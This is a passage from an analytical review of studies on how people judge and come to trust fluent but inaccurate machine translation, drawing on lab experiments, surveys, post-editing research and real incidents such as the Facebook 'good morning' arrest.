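| None | 63 | none | less accurate |
| Some | 353 | fluency errors only | less accurate |
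| High | 36 | all three kinds | as accurate as with correct translations |

Costly errors had a large effect on the choices. In the researchers' statistical model, they cut the odds of picking the right picture to about a ninth of the odds with a correct translation. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 50% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. (The exact figure varies with knowledge of Spanish, so this is only a rough guide.)

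As the 2018 pilot and the believability ratings would suggest, the visitors with some Spanish noticed "the aol" but missed the error about the girls in glasses. The visitors with no Spanish did not give lower ratings even for the fluency errors, which native English speakers had spotted from the English alone when the researchers checked the material. This is harder to explain, because one would expect readers who know no Spanish to depend most on the English.

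The small number of visitors with no Spanish may be part of the explanation. Each of the three conditions had about 21 of them, and each saw two errors, which gives about 42 marks for each kind of error. "Did not notice" here means that the marks were not significantly lower than those for correct translations, and with so few marks a modest difference would be hard to detect. The group with some Spanish was more than five times as large, and it ranged from people who remember a few words from school to people who can hold a conversation. The finding that highly proficient visitors lost no accuracy rests on about a dozen people in each condition.

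Another possibility is that visitors with no Spanish doubted the correct translations too. Overall, people who knew less Spanish tended to give lower marks for quality. If visitors with no Spanish often chose "unclear" for correct translations, the faulty ones would not stand out. Someone who cannot read a Spanish sentence may reasonably call any English version of it unclear.

### Whether they would use the system again

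The visitors' willingness to use the system again averaged 2.81 out of five after fluency errors, 2.90 after harmful adequacy errors and 3.00 after harmless ones. The first two groups were each significantly less willing than the third but did not differ significantly from each other.

This complicates the 2018 finding that only disfluency matters, because a wrong meaning did affect people's attitude to the system when it led them to choose the wrong picture and they were told so. The harmless group also saw mistranslations, including some of the same sentences, but their choices were mostly right and they had no indication that the English was wrong. This evidence suggests that people lose trust when they notice an error, either because the text looks odd or because acting on it goes wrong. The 2018 pilot also gave people a human translation to help them notice errors, but this may not have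 worked.

The gaps are very small, however, at most 0.19 of a point on a five-point scale, and they are surprisingly precise. If each group had about 150 people, a gap of 0.10 could be significant only if ratings varied by no more than about 0.4 of a point around the average after adjusting for age, experience and other factors. People usually disagree far more than that on a five-point scale. Xiao and colleagues also report standard errors of about 0.20 for each average, twice the gap between the costly and harmless groups. That gap could still be significant if most of the uncertainty is common to all three averages, which can happen with adjusted figures. Still, the direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size.

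No group saw four correct translations, and nobody rated the system beforehand. The experiment can therefore show that willingness differed between kinds of error, but not how far errors lowered it. Visitors learned from the feedback that their choice was wrong, but not that the translation was to blame, so some may have liked the system less because they had failed at the task. Xiao and colleagues add that visitors who volunteer for a language experiment may check translations more carefully than most people do, and that helping a fictional character find a lost item carries little risk.

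### Relying on a translation without believing it

Xiao and colleagues also argue that people who do not know the source language rely too much on machine translation because they cannot evaluate it and do not know what else to do, not because they are sure it is right. If so, warning them that translations can be wrong would help little, since they already suspect it.

Several results fit this view. Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices and generally rated the translations lower. Visitors who had encountered costly errors were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, which suggests they were looking for a way to check the translations. Checking did not help them unless they knew Spanish well.

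But the experiment could not really separate the two explanations, because visitors had to choose a picture whatever they thought of the translation. They could not ask for another translation or write back to the speaker, whereas most people who get a strange message in ordinary life can at least ask what it means.

Xiao and colleagues measured confidence in the choice of picture, and a visitor may feel sure of the translation but unsure which of two photographs fits it better. The differences in confidence were also modest. With knowledge of Spanish treated as a single scale, one step up raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by only about a quarter. Visitors were about as confident after a misleading message as after a correct one, so some of those who chose the wrong picture must have been reasonably confident.

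The evidence on strategies is weaker still. Visitors chose from three descriptions of how they had judged the translations: by intuition or with no strategy, by comparing the Spanish and the English, or by using their knowledge of Spanish. The last two are of little use to a reader who knows no Spanish. Such a reader would most obviously ask whether the English makes sense, as the translators who rated believability seem to have done, but that option was not on the list. Someone who used this method would probably have ticked "no strategy". The analysis also reports how each of the three error groups differed in its choice of strategy, but it has no group that saw no errors, so it is unclear what all three differed from.

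A better test would let people replace the machine translation but deduct points when they did. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with spoken French. Their 45 participants heard French sentences and read a machine's English version of each. For every sentence, they could accept the machine's version or ask for a professional translation. A computer program then used the resulting English passage to answer a question. Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, with a deduction for each professional translation they had requested. They lost six points if an error they hadn't caught led to a wrong answer. They saw the outcome of each of the 16 questions before moving on to the next.

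The researchers chose the material so that the machine translation caused a wrong answer in 11 of the 16 questions. A participant who accepted every machine translation would have finished with five right answers and a score of −6, while one who replaced them all would have scored zero.

Participants did distrust the machine, but over the 16 questions only those with intermediate or fluent French got better at replacing just the sentences that mattered. To avoid the penalty, the 13 people with basic French tended to request more and more professional translations, even for sentences that were fine, and they missed more points as they went along. Their average score was 39, compared with 57 for the fluent group, although the program answered nearly as many questions correctly for them (64% against 70%).

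This supports part of what Xiao and colleagues claim. People who could hardly check the source did not keep believing the machine when they had another option, but they still could not tell which sentences to doubt. This does not show how confident they were, and people learn to distrust a system that fails on 11 of 16 questions much faster than they would a good one. The groups were also very small, and some participants had help from transcripts or highlighted errors.

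Han and colleagues also sorted the errors by type and found that people learned fastest from incomplete or unnatural English and from errors caused by noisy or similar-sounding speech. Participants were worst at using the topic as a clue, even though the system did worse on sport than on science. Han and colleagues link the ease of learning from unnatural English to the 2018 pilot. In both experiments, people reacted most readily to errors they could see.

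### How long the distrust lasts

In the 2018 pilot, one good translation was enough to restore trust after a bad one. The museum visitors also saw a correct translation before they rated the system, yet the differences between the groups remained. The two results may not conflict, because the museum visitors had seen two errors in four messages and the 2018 readers only one in five. The questions also differed, with one about trust in the system so far and the other about willingness to use it again.

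A longer experiment, on answers to questions rather than translations, suggests that the number of errors matters. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions with answers that seemed to come from an AI system, each with a confidence percentage. People decided whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their decision and then learned the truth. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers, and people had only the system's signals to go on, much like readers who cannot use the source text.

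The confidence percentages were usually helpful, because they tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But after the first ten questions, some people saw a run of wrong answers with confidence of 70% or more before the percentages became helpful again. The table shows how the length of the run affected later bets and winnings.

| Confident wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
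|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 188 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 193 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 158 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 147 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 118 |

One confident mistake lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be chance (p = 0.24). Three or more mistakes lowered bets significantly, and after five, bets had not recovered by the end of the experiment. This fits the quick recovery in 2018, when people had seen only one bad translation. It also suggests recovery would be slower for someone who kept discovering errors.

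The comparison with translation is loose. A fluent sentence may work like a high confidence score, since both suggest that the system is competent, but nobody has tested whether readers treat them alike. The people placing bets also learned the outcome 60 times in a few minutes and lost money when they were wrong. Someone who reads translated messages may wait months for a correction, and may never realize that the translation caused a misunderstanding.

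Lower trust reduced people's winnings in the betting experiment. After making five confident mistakes, the system became reliable again, but people no longer used its signals as well. They judged its answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% for people who had seen no confident mistakes, and their winnings grew by 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar pattern among people who made predictions with an AI adviser. When relying on the adviser had made a prediction worse, people who learned the outcome trusted it less on the next prediction, and their errors grew. Readers who discover that a translation was wrong may likewise start to ignore good translations, which is a loss for anyone who has no other way to read the text.

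People report very different reactions to finding errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people described how their trust had changed after language models gave them invented information. Trust had not changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20% and had fallen a lot for 31%. Some of those who lost the most trust had apparently not known that models invent things until the survey showed them an example. Others trusted the models in general but checked anything important. One said they would never trust ChatGPT on complex questions in fields they knew nothing about. A person following that rule could not use machine translation for any important text in a language they cannot read.

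## What changes when the reader can see or understand the source

A reader who knows the source language can compare the two texts. In the museum experiment, visitors with strong Spanish gave lower marks to all three kinds of faulty translation. But readers who see the source, or even understand it, may still miss what a translation has changed. Some find the original too hard to compare in detail, and some know the language but not the subject.

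### A readable version against a faithful one

Mao and colleagues designed their experiment so that every participant could read the source. They recruited 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, through the survey site Prolific, and excluded two others who reported knowing Chinese. Participants used a prototype called TransLingo, which appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and then back into English. The screen showed all three texts, so participants could compare the original English with the final version.

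TransLingo was a mock-up that showed only texts the researchers had prepared in advance. For the readable version, ChatGPT-4 paraphrased each English source to make it easy to read while keeping its general topic. For the faithful version, a researcher revised the paraphrase to restore content it had simplified or left out. Each participant saw two texts, both simple or both complex, in one of the two versions. The simple texts were stories ChatGPT-4 had written for primary school pupils, averaging 15 words per sentence. The complex texts came from an old English translation of the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius and averaged 72 words per sentence.

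The researchers checked how much of each source survived by counting the distinct content words that appeared in both the source and the version, then dividing by the number that appeared in either. For the simple texts, the overlap was 0.38 in the readable version and 0.71 in the faithful one. For the complex texts, it was 0.14 and 0.45. Replacing a rare word with a common synonym lowers the overlap without changing the meaning, so these figures don't measure adequacy. The faithful versions also scored higher on two automatic measures that allow for synonyms, but no human expert rated how much meaning each version had lost.

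After reading both texts, people rated the translations and the system. The table shows the average ratings. The last row averages six scores for how comfortable people would feel using TransLingo to translate personal information, on topics from favourite foods to money and sex.

| Rating | Scale | Simple, readable | Simple, faithful | Complex, readable | Complex, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
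| Quality of the translation | 1–7 | 5.27 | 5.85 | 5.21 | 5.23 |
| Intelligence of the system | 1–7 | 5.81 | 6.21 | 5.64 | 5.54 |
| Human-like understanding and planning | 0–10 | 5.77 | 6.82 | 6.22 | 5.72 |
| Trust in its performance | 0–10 | 6.70 | 7.43 | 6.73 | 6.57 |
| Willingness to disclose | 1–4 | 2.71 | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.84 |

Quality was the main outcome, and Mao and colleagues did not predict which version people would rate higher. They reasoned that people might prefer the text that was easier to read or, since they could see the source, the one that kept more of it. With the simple texts, people rated the faithful version 0.58 points higher, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If one person from each group rated a translation, the person given the faithful version would give the higher mark about two times in three. With the complex texts, the difference was 0.02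 points (g = 0.01), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.41.

The advantage of the faithful version therefore depended on the kind of text (interaction p = 0.034), though this is fairly weak evidence. Mao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an interaction explaining about four times as much of the variation as the one they found. If the true effect is as small as the observed one, an experiment of this size would detect it only a little more than half the time.

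The tests of how people saw the system were exploratory and corrected for multiple comparisons. With the simple texts, the faithful version raised perceived intelligence (g = 0.49), human-like qualities (g = 0.52) and trust (g = 0.40). With the complex texts, none of these differed reliably between versions. The interaction between text complexity and version was significant for all three measures, but only narrowly for trust (p = 0.041), and Mao and colleagues advise caution about that result.

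The study found no reliable effect on willingness to disclose personal information. With the simple texts, though, all six disclosure scores were higher for the faithful version, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, and the study may have been too small to confirm differences of that size. People who trusted the system more were also more willing to disclose in all six areas (standardised coefficients of 0.36 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect link). Since everyone gave all these ratings in one survey, some of that link may come from people who tend to rate everything highly.

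People gave the readable version of Marcus Aurelius almost the same mark for quality as the readable stories, although it kept far less of its source. Mao and colleagues call this an "evaluability gap": people could see the source, but their ratings did not reflect how much of it the output had kept. We can't tell why from their data. Comparing 72-word sentences is hard, so people may have missed the cuts and relied on how easily the output read. They may also have noticed the cuts and accepted them in exchange for plain English. Separate ratings of readability and faithfulness would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers asked for only one mark.

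The comparison between versions is also flawed because the researchers tested the two versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when opinions of AI were changing. They randomly assigned people only to simple or complex texts. If, for example, people gave ratings 0.3 points higher in the period when they rated the faithful versions, the real effect of faithfulness would be an advantage of about 0.3 points for simple texts and a disadvantage of about 0.3 points for complex ones. A general shift in ratings would not explain the difference between simple and complex texts, so that result is more reliable than the separate figures for each.

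Participants also had an easier task than most people who check a translation, since both the source and the output were in their own language. But the readable versions contained simplifications rather than planted mistakes, so the experiment was a better test of whether people notice lost detail than of whether they would catch a sentence that means the opposite of its source.

### Why marks for fluency and adequacy rise together

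Raters who mark fluency and adequacy separately still tend to give a translation similar marks for both. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) had human judges rate systems that translated between English and four other European languages. Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, counts more than 100 judges, many of them students or participants in the evaluation, and more than 81,000 judgements. Lim and colleagues cite the 2007 evaluation for the view that fluency and accuracy are highly correlated and hard for raters to tell apart.

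*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers of the WMT competition concluded in 2016 that fluency scores closely followed adequacy scores. From 2017 they based their official ranking on direct assessment of adequacy.

One explanation for the correlation is that fluency influences the rater, so that a well-written sentence gets credit for meaning it does not convey. Another is that the two qualities really do occur together, because good systems are better at both and easy sentences are easier to translate both accurately and fluently. A simple model includes both possibilities:

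adequacy mark = meaning conveyed + b × fluency + chance

A correlation between fluency and adequacy ratings across many sentences cannot show whether fluency influences raters, because it could come entirely from a link between fluency and the meaning conveyed. An experiment could test this by damaging the grammar of some translations without changing their meaning, then asking raters who can see the source to mark adequacy. Any drop in their marks would show the size of fluency's influence.

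Comparing several translations of the same sentence is a partial substitute, because it removes differences in sentence difficulty. Lim and colleagues did this using human error ratings, on which a perfect translation scores 25 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. One German translation of "I issued you a refund of the book" uses the verb for "gave" and scored 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. Another uses the exact verb for "issued", but in a tense usually found in formal writing, and scored 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency.

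Fluency and accuracy scores showed the Simpson's paradox described earlier. Their correlation was 0.39 across all the machine translations but usually negative among translations of the same sentence. If fluency strongly influenced the accuracy scores, the more fluent of two translations of a sentence would also tend to score higher for accuracy. So most of the overall correlation in these data probably comes from differences between sentences.

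However, the raters in that study marked individual errors instead of giving overall marks. They put each error in one category, so an error that counted against accuracy did not also count against fluency, which may push the two scores apart. More than half of the machine translations also had a perfect score on each quality, which leaves little variation to study. Raters who give one general mark for meaning may be easier to influence.

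Popović's 2021 data suggest some influence of this kind, since wrong words were less likely to have seemed comprehensible when one person made both judgements than when two people did. Someone who found a word hard to understand may look at it more critically when the source appears, or may simply have consistent standards. Both explanations of the correlation are probably partly right, but these studies do not show how much each contributes.

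### Crowd workers and professional translators

If non-experts rely more on how a translation reads, they should have more trouble telling good machine output from human work. Freitag and colleagues took ten English–German and ten Chinese–English translations from the 2020 WMT competition, including versions by human translators, and asked crowd workers and professional translators to score each segment from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals identified every error instead. A minor error usually added one point and a major error five, so a lower total was better. Raters did not know which translations were human.

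The table shows how some of the translations ranked, together with the competition's own ranking. The competition's English–German raters were researchers and translators, while its Chinese–English raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source.

| Translation | Competition | Crowd workers | Professionals, 0–6 mark | Professionals, error count |
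|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English–German* | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| *Chinese–English* | | | | |
| Human A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 of 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Crowd workers ranked a machine translation first for Chinese–English, and the competition's raters ranked one of the human translations last. The crowd workers also gave higher scores. For English–German, they gave the best human translation 5.31 and the best machine translation 5.11, while the professionals gave them 5.16 and 3.95.

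The error counts help explain why. Professionals who counted errors gave ordinary human translations into German an average of 0.53 penalty points per segment for accuracy and 0.31 for fluency, compared with 1.77 and 0.64 for machine translations. Accuracy errors accounted for almost four-fifths of the gap between humans and machines, and the share was about the same for Chinese–English. Raters who judged mainly by how well the text read would have missed most of the difference.

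This does not prove that the crowd workers judged by fluency, and their low ranking of the human paraphrase suggests a different bias. Linguists had produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing human translation as much as possible, and Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. Someone who checks a translation by matching its words to the source will penalise a free but accurate version. Each segment also received only one crowd rating, compared with three from professionals, so the crowd rankings are noisier.

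*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier evaluation in 11 languages in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did for both fluency and adequacy, and did very little post-editing. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that the researchers who ran this evaluation think people without training may not notice subtle differences between translations, and tend to accept translations that are hard to fix.

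Language models have made machine and human translations harder to compare, even for experts. In a preliminary comparison for *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024), experts tended to give human translations higher scores but often disagreed about which version was better. In the 2026 English–Russian study, professional translators rated two systems above the human version for accuracy.

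*AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) found that readers who often used AI were no better than others at detecting the AI translations. Several participants said the translations lacked the cues they usually associated with AI writing. People may learn to recognise one system's patterns, but those patterns can change with the next model.

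A single overall score can also hide how much accuracy and fluency each contributed to a ranking. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, show that the ranking depends mainly on whichever quality varies more among the systems. They measure the balance as

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

where the variances describe how widely the systems' average penalties for each quality spread. For the ten English–German translations in the 2020 data, β is about 0.94, so the overall ranking is nearly a ranking by accuracy. If all the systems conveyed the meaning equally well, the same scoring method would rank them almost entirely by fluency. Shayegh and Kazemi therefore suggest giving some systems more weight than others to set the balance deliberately. A legal translation service, for instance, might want β to be high.

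### Errors that post-editors miss

Post-editors can see the source and are required to use it, but whether they find mistakes still depends on where they look. *Exploring Adequacy Errors in Neural Machine Translation* explains that post-editors have more trouble finding errors of meaning in neural output because clumsy wording accompanies these errors less often. The most prominent examples are omissions and additions, which post-editors can find only by comparing the translation with the source.

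Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, compared students' post-editing of output from Google's statistical and neural systems. In 2014, 43 Japanese students of English had post-edited the statistical system's Japanese translation of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. Yamada repeated the exercise with 28 students and the neural system's 2017 translation of the same passage.

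| | Statistical, 2014 | Neural, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine's text | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors left after editing, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Effort, where translating from scratch is 100 | 75 | 79 |

The students who edited neural output changed less of the text but found the task about as tiring, and they corrected a smaller share of the major errors. Yamada attributes this to the errors being similar to those a human translator makes. The statistical system left words untranslated and made grammatical mistakes, which are easy to spot. The neural system mostly made mistakes of meaning, as the students did when they translated from scratch.

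In one sentence, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer", meaning that he sought its help. In the Japanese translation, he moved to the company. This was fluent and plausible, and most students left it unchanged. The sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors that remained after editing. In another sentence, Jobs "was credited in *Toy Story* (1995) as an executive producer". In the translation, he joined as a member. Students edited this sentence more than average, but some wrote instead that he had invested money, which was also wrong. Some errors survived because students did not notice them, and others because students could not work out the right meaning.

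Yamada's comparison does not establish that neural errors are harder to correct. The paper's conclusion describes the difference in correction rates as not significant, and the neural rate is based on ten errors in one short text. The two sentences about Amelio and *Toy Story* also caused the most trouble in 2014, when the translation system was statistical. The neural system may have removed the easy errors and left the hard ones. If students corrected 90% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones, whichever system made them, they would correct 77% of the errors in a text with 21 easy and ten hard ones, but only 70% in a text with five of each. These invented numbers come close to Yamada's results without assuming that any error became harder to see.

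The students who worked on neural output also produced better translations, because they had fewer errors to find. Yamada still judges their work below professional standard, comparing it with an 85% correction rate from a study of English-to-Italian post-editing. That rate is a rough benchmark because it comes from one study of a different language pair. Even in that study, post-editors corrected fluency errors more successfully than accuracy errors.

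The students' knowledge of English may have mattered as much as their editing skills. They averaged about 800 on TOEIC, an English test scored out of 990, and Yamada cites a report that neural systems of the time could score 900 or more. A person whose English is weaker than the machine's will sometimes trust their own misreading over a correct translation, or make the same mistake as the machine.

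More advanced students can do better. Jia, Carl and Wang (2019), in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?*, studied 30 first-year postgraduate translation students working from English into Chinese. Their edited neural machine translations were as fluent and accurate as the translations they wrote from scratch, but this comparison does not show how many of the machine's errors they caught.

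Knowing the subject can matter as much as knowing the language. Vintar and Repar also had 15 master's students in translation post-edit neural machine translations from English into Slovene and label every error by type and seriousness, with three students working on each text. In a news article about Donald Trump's attempt to postpone an election, the system left out the postponement, so in the Slovene version he had proposed the presidential election in November. It also reversed the meaning of a sentence that began "There is little evidence". Both Slovene sentences were believable, but all three students labelled both errors as serious.

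The students did less well with a geology text that described the precipitation of calcium carbonate, the process by which the mineral comes out of water as a solid. The system used the Slovene word for precipitation in the sense of rain and snow, and none of the three students marked this as a critical error. But all three students working on a chemistry text marked a phrase with the right words in the wrong grammatical case as a major error. Vintar and Repar conclude that translation students seem much more sensitive to errors in grammar than in terminology.

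Students also concentrated on one segment at a time and missed inconsistencies between sentences. In an economics text, for example, the system translated "plant" sometimes as a living plant and sometimes as a piece of equipment. Some of the students' corrections made the text worse, as when one student replaced the correct Slovene term for "adduction" with the word for "use".

These examples come from three students per text, who disagreed widely. On the legal text, one student marked 21 errors and another marked 54. This makes it hard to calculate a detection rate, because there is no agreed list of errors to count against.

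## Trust in everyday and high-stakes use

People who use machine translation at home or at work are rarely told about its errors, as participants in experiments are, so they have to judge it from what they can observe. There is little research on how they do so. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), a review, reports that researchers have mostly worked on improving the systems and that studies involving ordinary users are still rare. The existing studies suggest that people rely on small tests of their own, years of harmless use, and how a message reads, any of which can fail to reveal a fluent mistranslation.

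### Tests with known answers

In January 2025, more than three million English speakers moved to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform also known as RedNote, because of a possible US ban on TikTok. Within days, the platform added a translation function based on large language models. In *Machine Translation in the Wild*, Sui He (2026) studied how users reacted, using the 300 most prominent comments on each of the 11 official posts that promoted the function, along with the replies to those comments. After cleaning, the dataset contained 6,723 comments.

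Two language models sorted the comments into opinions, tests of the function and everything else, and labelled the opinions positive, neutral or negative. The analysis covers only the 4,519 comments on which both models agreed. Of the 3,045 opinions among them, 78% were positive and 18% negative. The most common complaint was that the function did not work or did not appear, and fewer people complained about translation quality. The models disagreed on a third of the comments, perhaps the sarcastic or ambiguous ones, so the true share of positive opinions could differ.

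A further 679 comments were tests, and Sui He examined 136 of them. The English and Chinese ones were mostly greetings, names such as KFC, or single words such as "abandon", which often comes near the start of English vocabulary books. Other users typed codes, such as 73 76 79 86 69 89 79 85, which spells "I LOVE YOU" in ASCII, a system that assigns numbers to letters. The function translated it correctly. Users also tried Morse code, Braille and slang abbreviations such as "xswl", which stands for a Chinese phrase about dying of laughter. One official post had encouraged this by asking for a translation of a row of circles and squares. Few people tried a complex sentence or a longer exchange in everyday language.

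A code is a good test in that the person who types it knows the answer and can check the output without knowing another language. But decoding ASCII never requires choosing between two senses of a word, and ambiguous words caused about a quarter of the misleading errors in Popović's reviews. Users who see the function crack a code may expect it to do as well on ordinary text, where they cannot check it. Sui He warns that this could lead to blind trust. The worry is reasonable, but there is no evidence for it in the comments, because nobody measured trust or tracked which translations these users later believed. People who comment on a launch announcement are also probably keener than most users.

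The platform's own announcement contained a fluent error. The Chinese title said the translation function had arrived, but the English beside it read "Translation is coming". An American who knew no Chinese could have concluded that the function was not available yet.

### Years of harmless use

Most people use machine translation for things that matter little. Vieira (2023), in *Machine Translation in Society*, presents a survey of 1,200 UK residents that he and three colleagues carried out in July 2019 and published in 2022. The sample matched the census for age, sex and ethnicity. The 911 people who had used machine translation gave these answers:

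| Answer | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Satisfied or very satisfied | 92.9% |
| Rated the translations as accurate | 67.7% |
| Used it for leisure | 80.1% |
| Used it for work | 27.8% |
| Thought that using it carried no risk | 76.8% |
| Had used it in a serious situation, such as in hospital or at a police station | 2.1% |

At least a quarter of users were satisfied without rating the translations as accurate. Someone who wants the gist of a friend's Facebook post may be happy with a translation they don't fully believe, so satisfaction is a poor measure of trust. Most users (76.6%) said they had used machine translation because it served their purpose, while 22.8% said they had used it for lack of a better alternative. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, attributed much of the museum visitors' reliance to having no alternative.

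When the researchers asked people about their ideal translator, many described accuracy in terms of grammar, and one wanted it to be "completely grammatically accurate". Vieira and his colleagues suggest that users focus on fluency because they usually cannot detect errors of meaning. The comments fit that explanation, but people asked to imagine a perfect translator may mention grammar simply because it is the easiest fault to name.

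Only 19 people reported using a machine translator in a serious situation, but their written comments show how easily a harmless habit can carry over into work. A border officer found it useful because it was quick. A hospital worker used Google Translate to explain medication to a Polish patient and ask about her pain. Both said they saw no risk. A third person used it to tell people detained under the Mental Health Act about their rights, and mentioned that an interpreter had once called the written information almost unintelligible.

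In that last case, the worker was translating out of English and could not read the result, so they could not judge its accuracy or notice even very clumsy wording. The patients could presumably see that the text was bad, but they were in a weak position to complain.

The survey is from 2019, before people used language models to translate, and the technology has probably spread at work since. Xiao and colleagues cite Vieira's *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (2024) as evidence that public service staff use machine translation frequently and without formal training. In Slator's *AI and MT use in UK public services*, an official of the Chartered Institute of Linguists, which published Vieira's report, called this use "unacknowledged and unmanaged".

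### Judging a message by how it reads

Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, recorded misunderstandings as they happened. In 2021, they had 19 pairs of people chat by text while playing a tenant and a landlord, a cleaner and a client, or a nanny and a parent. One person in each pair wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, a language spoken in Nigeria. Each person saw their partner's messages only as translated by Google Translate. They could mark messages that confused them, and the researchers showed them the original messages in interviews afterwards.

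In one study of machine-translated chats, 236 of the 628 messages (38%) caused a misunderstanding or needed correcting when participants went through them later. Yet several participants were very confident that the translations were accurate, often explaining that the conversation had flowed. One English speaker claimed to have understood everything "a hundred percent of the time". In one pair, the Igbo speaker called the chat smooth, while the English speaker said she would have been very frustrated if the conversation had been real.

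In the most worrying example, a parent wrote in English that one of the children was allergic to cashews, and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an EpiPen, an injector for severe reactions. The nanny understood from the Igbo translation that the child was stubborn, and replied, "I can handle them", which the parent took as a yes. The reply made sense as an answer to both versions of the message, so neither person had a reason to doubt the translation. Until he saw the transcript, the nanny told the interviewer that he had understood everything.

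Some fluent errors made people think worse of the person they were talking to instead of the translation system. An Igbo speaker playing a tenant asked politely when someone could come to fix the ceiling. The English translation read, "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling." The landlord was surprised by the tone and thought it was the tenant's own. Earlier in the same chat, when the system left some words in Igbo, he had correctly blamed the machine. Studies that measure only trust in the system would miss this effect, because the reader's opinion of the system may not change.

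Unlike the museum visitors, these participants could ask what a strange message meant, but they usually didn't. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages in which people ignored the part they didn't understand, 21 in which they guessed and 20 in which they asked for clarification. The counts are rough because they depend on what people mentioned in the interviews. When recipients didn't ask, a vague but relevant reply often persuaded the sender that the message had been understood.

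Experience with bad translations did not necessarily make people more careful. The Igbo and Farsi speakers had used poor translations in their languages before, and they tolerated errors more readily than the others.

Robertson and Díaz conclude that people judge accuracy by fluency and the flow of the dialogue. They base this on participants' accounts of their judgements and on cases where those judgements were wrong. They did not show anyone a clumsy version of the same message, so they could not separate the effect of smooth wording from that of a reply that fitted the conversation. The participants also knew that no child was at risk, and may have checked less than they would in real life. But those who wrote in the other languages knew English well, which sometimes helped them guess what a literal translation meant, and most people who need a translator do not have that help.

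### The arrest over "good morning"

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, posted a Facebook photo of himself beside a bulldozer, with a coffee and a cigarette. The Arabic caption meant "good morning", but Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, as Haaretz reported in *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). Police arrested him on suspicion of incitement, realised their mistake while questioning him, and released him after a few hours.

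According to Haaretz, no officer who spoke Arabic had read the post before the arrest. The original was on the same page, and almost anyone who knew colloquial Arabic could have settled the question in seconds. A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest and release to Magid (2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*). According to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2017, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*), police would neither confirm nor deny the rest of Haaretz's account.

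*Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* reports that Facebook apologised to the man and his family and told Gizmodo that its systems had made an error, without explaining how. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* (2017) reports that Facebook had announced a switch to neural translation in August 2017. Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log suggested possible causes in the comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). The caption was a single colloquial word, one letter away from a word for "slaughter them". One reader also found a rare dictionary sense of the verb, to attack in the morning. Another tried the word in Google Translate and got "Become them". An officer who knew no Arabic could therefore have found a reason for doubt by trying a second translator.

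Martindale and Carpuat cite the arrest as a reason to study trust in translation. It shows how much harm one believed error can do, but it is weak evidence about fluency. A phrase as short as "attack them" gives a reader almost nothing to judge as well or badly written. The photo probably made the threat believable more than the wording did, because attackers had used bulldozers before and the police had this in mind. Police also do not need to be sure before they detain someone, so an officer who thought the translation was probably wrong might still have made the arrest, much as a museum visitor had to choose a picture without being sure of the English. To learn whether fluency played a part, we would need to know what the officers would have done with the same threat in broken Hebrew, and a report of a single incident cannot show that.

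### Discharge instructions

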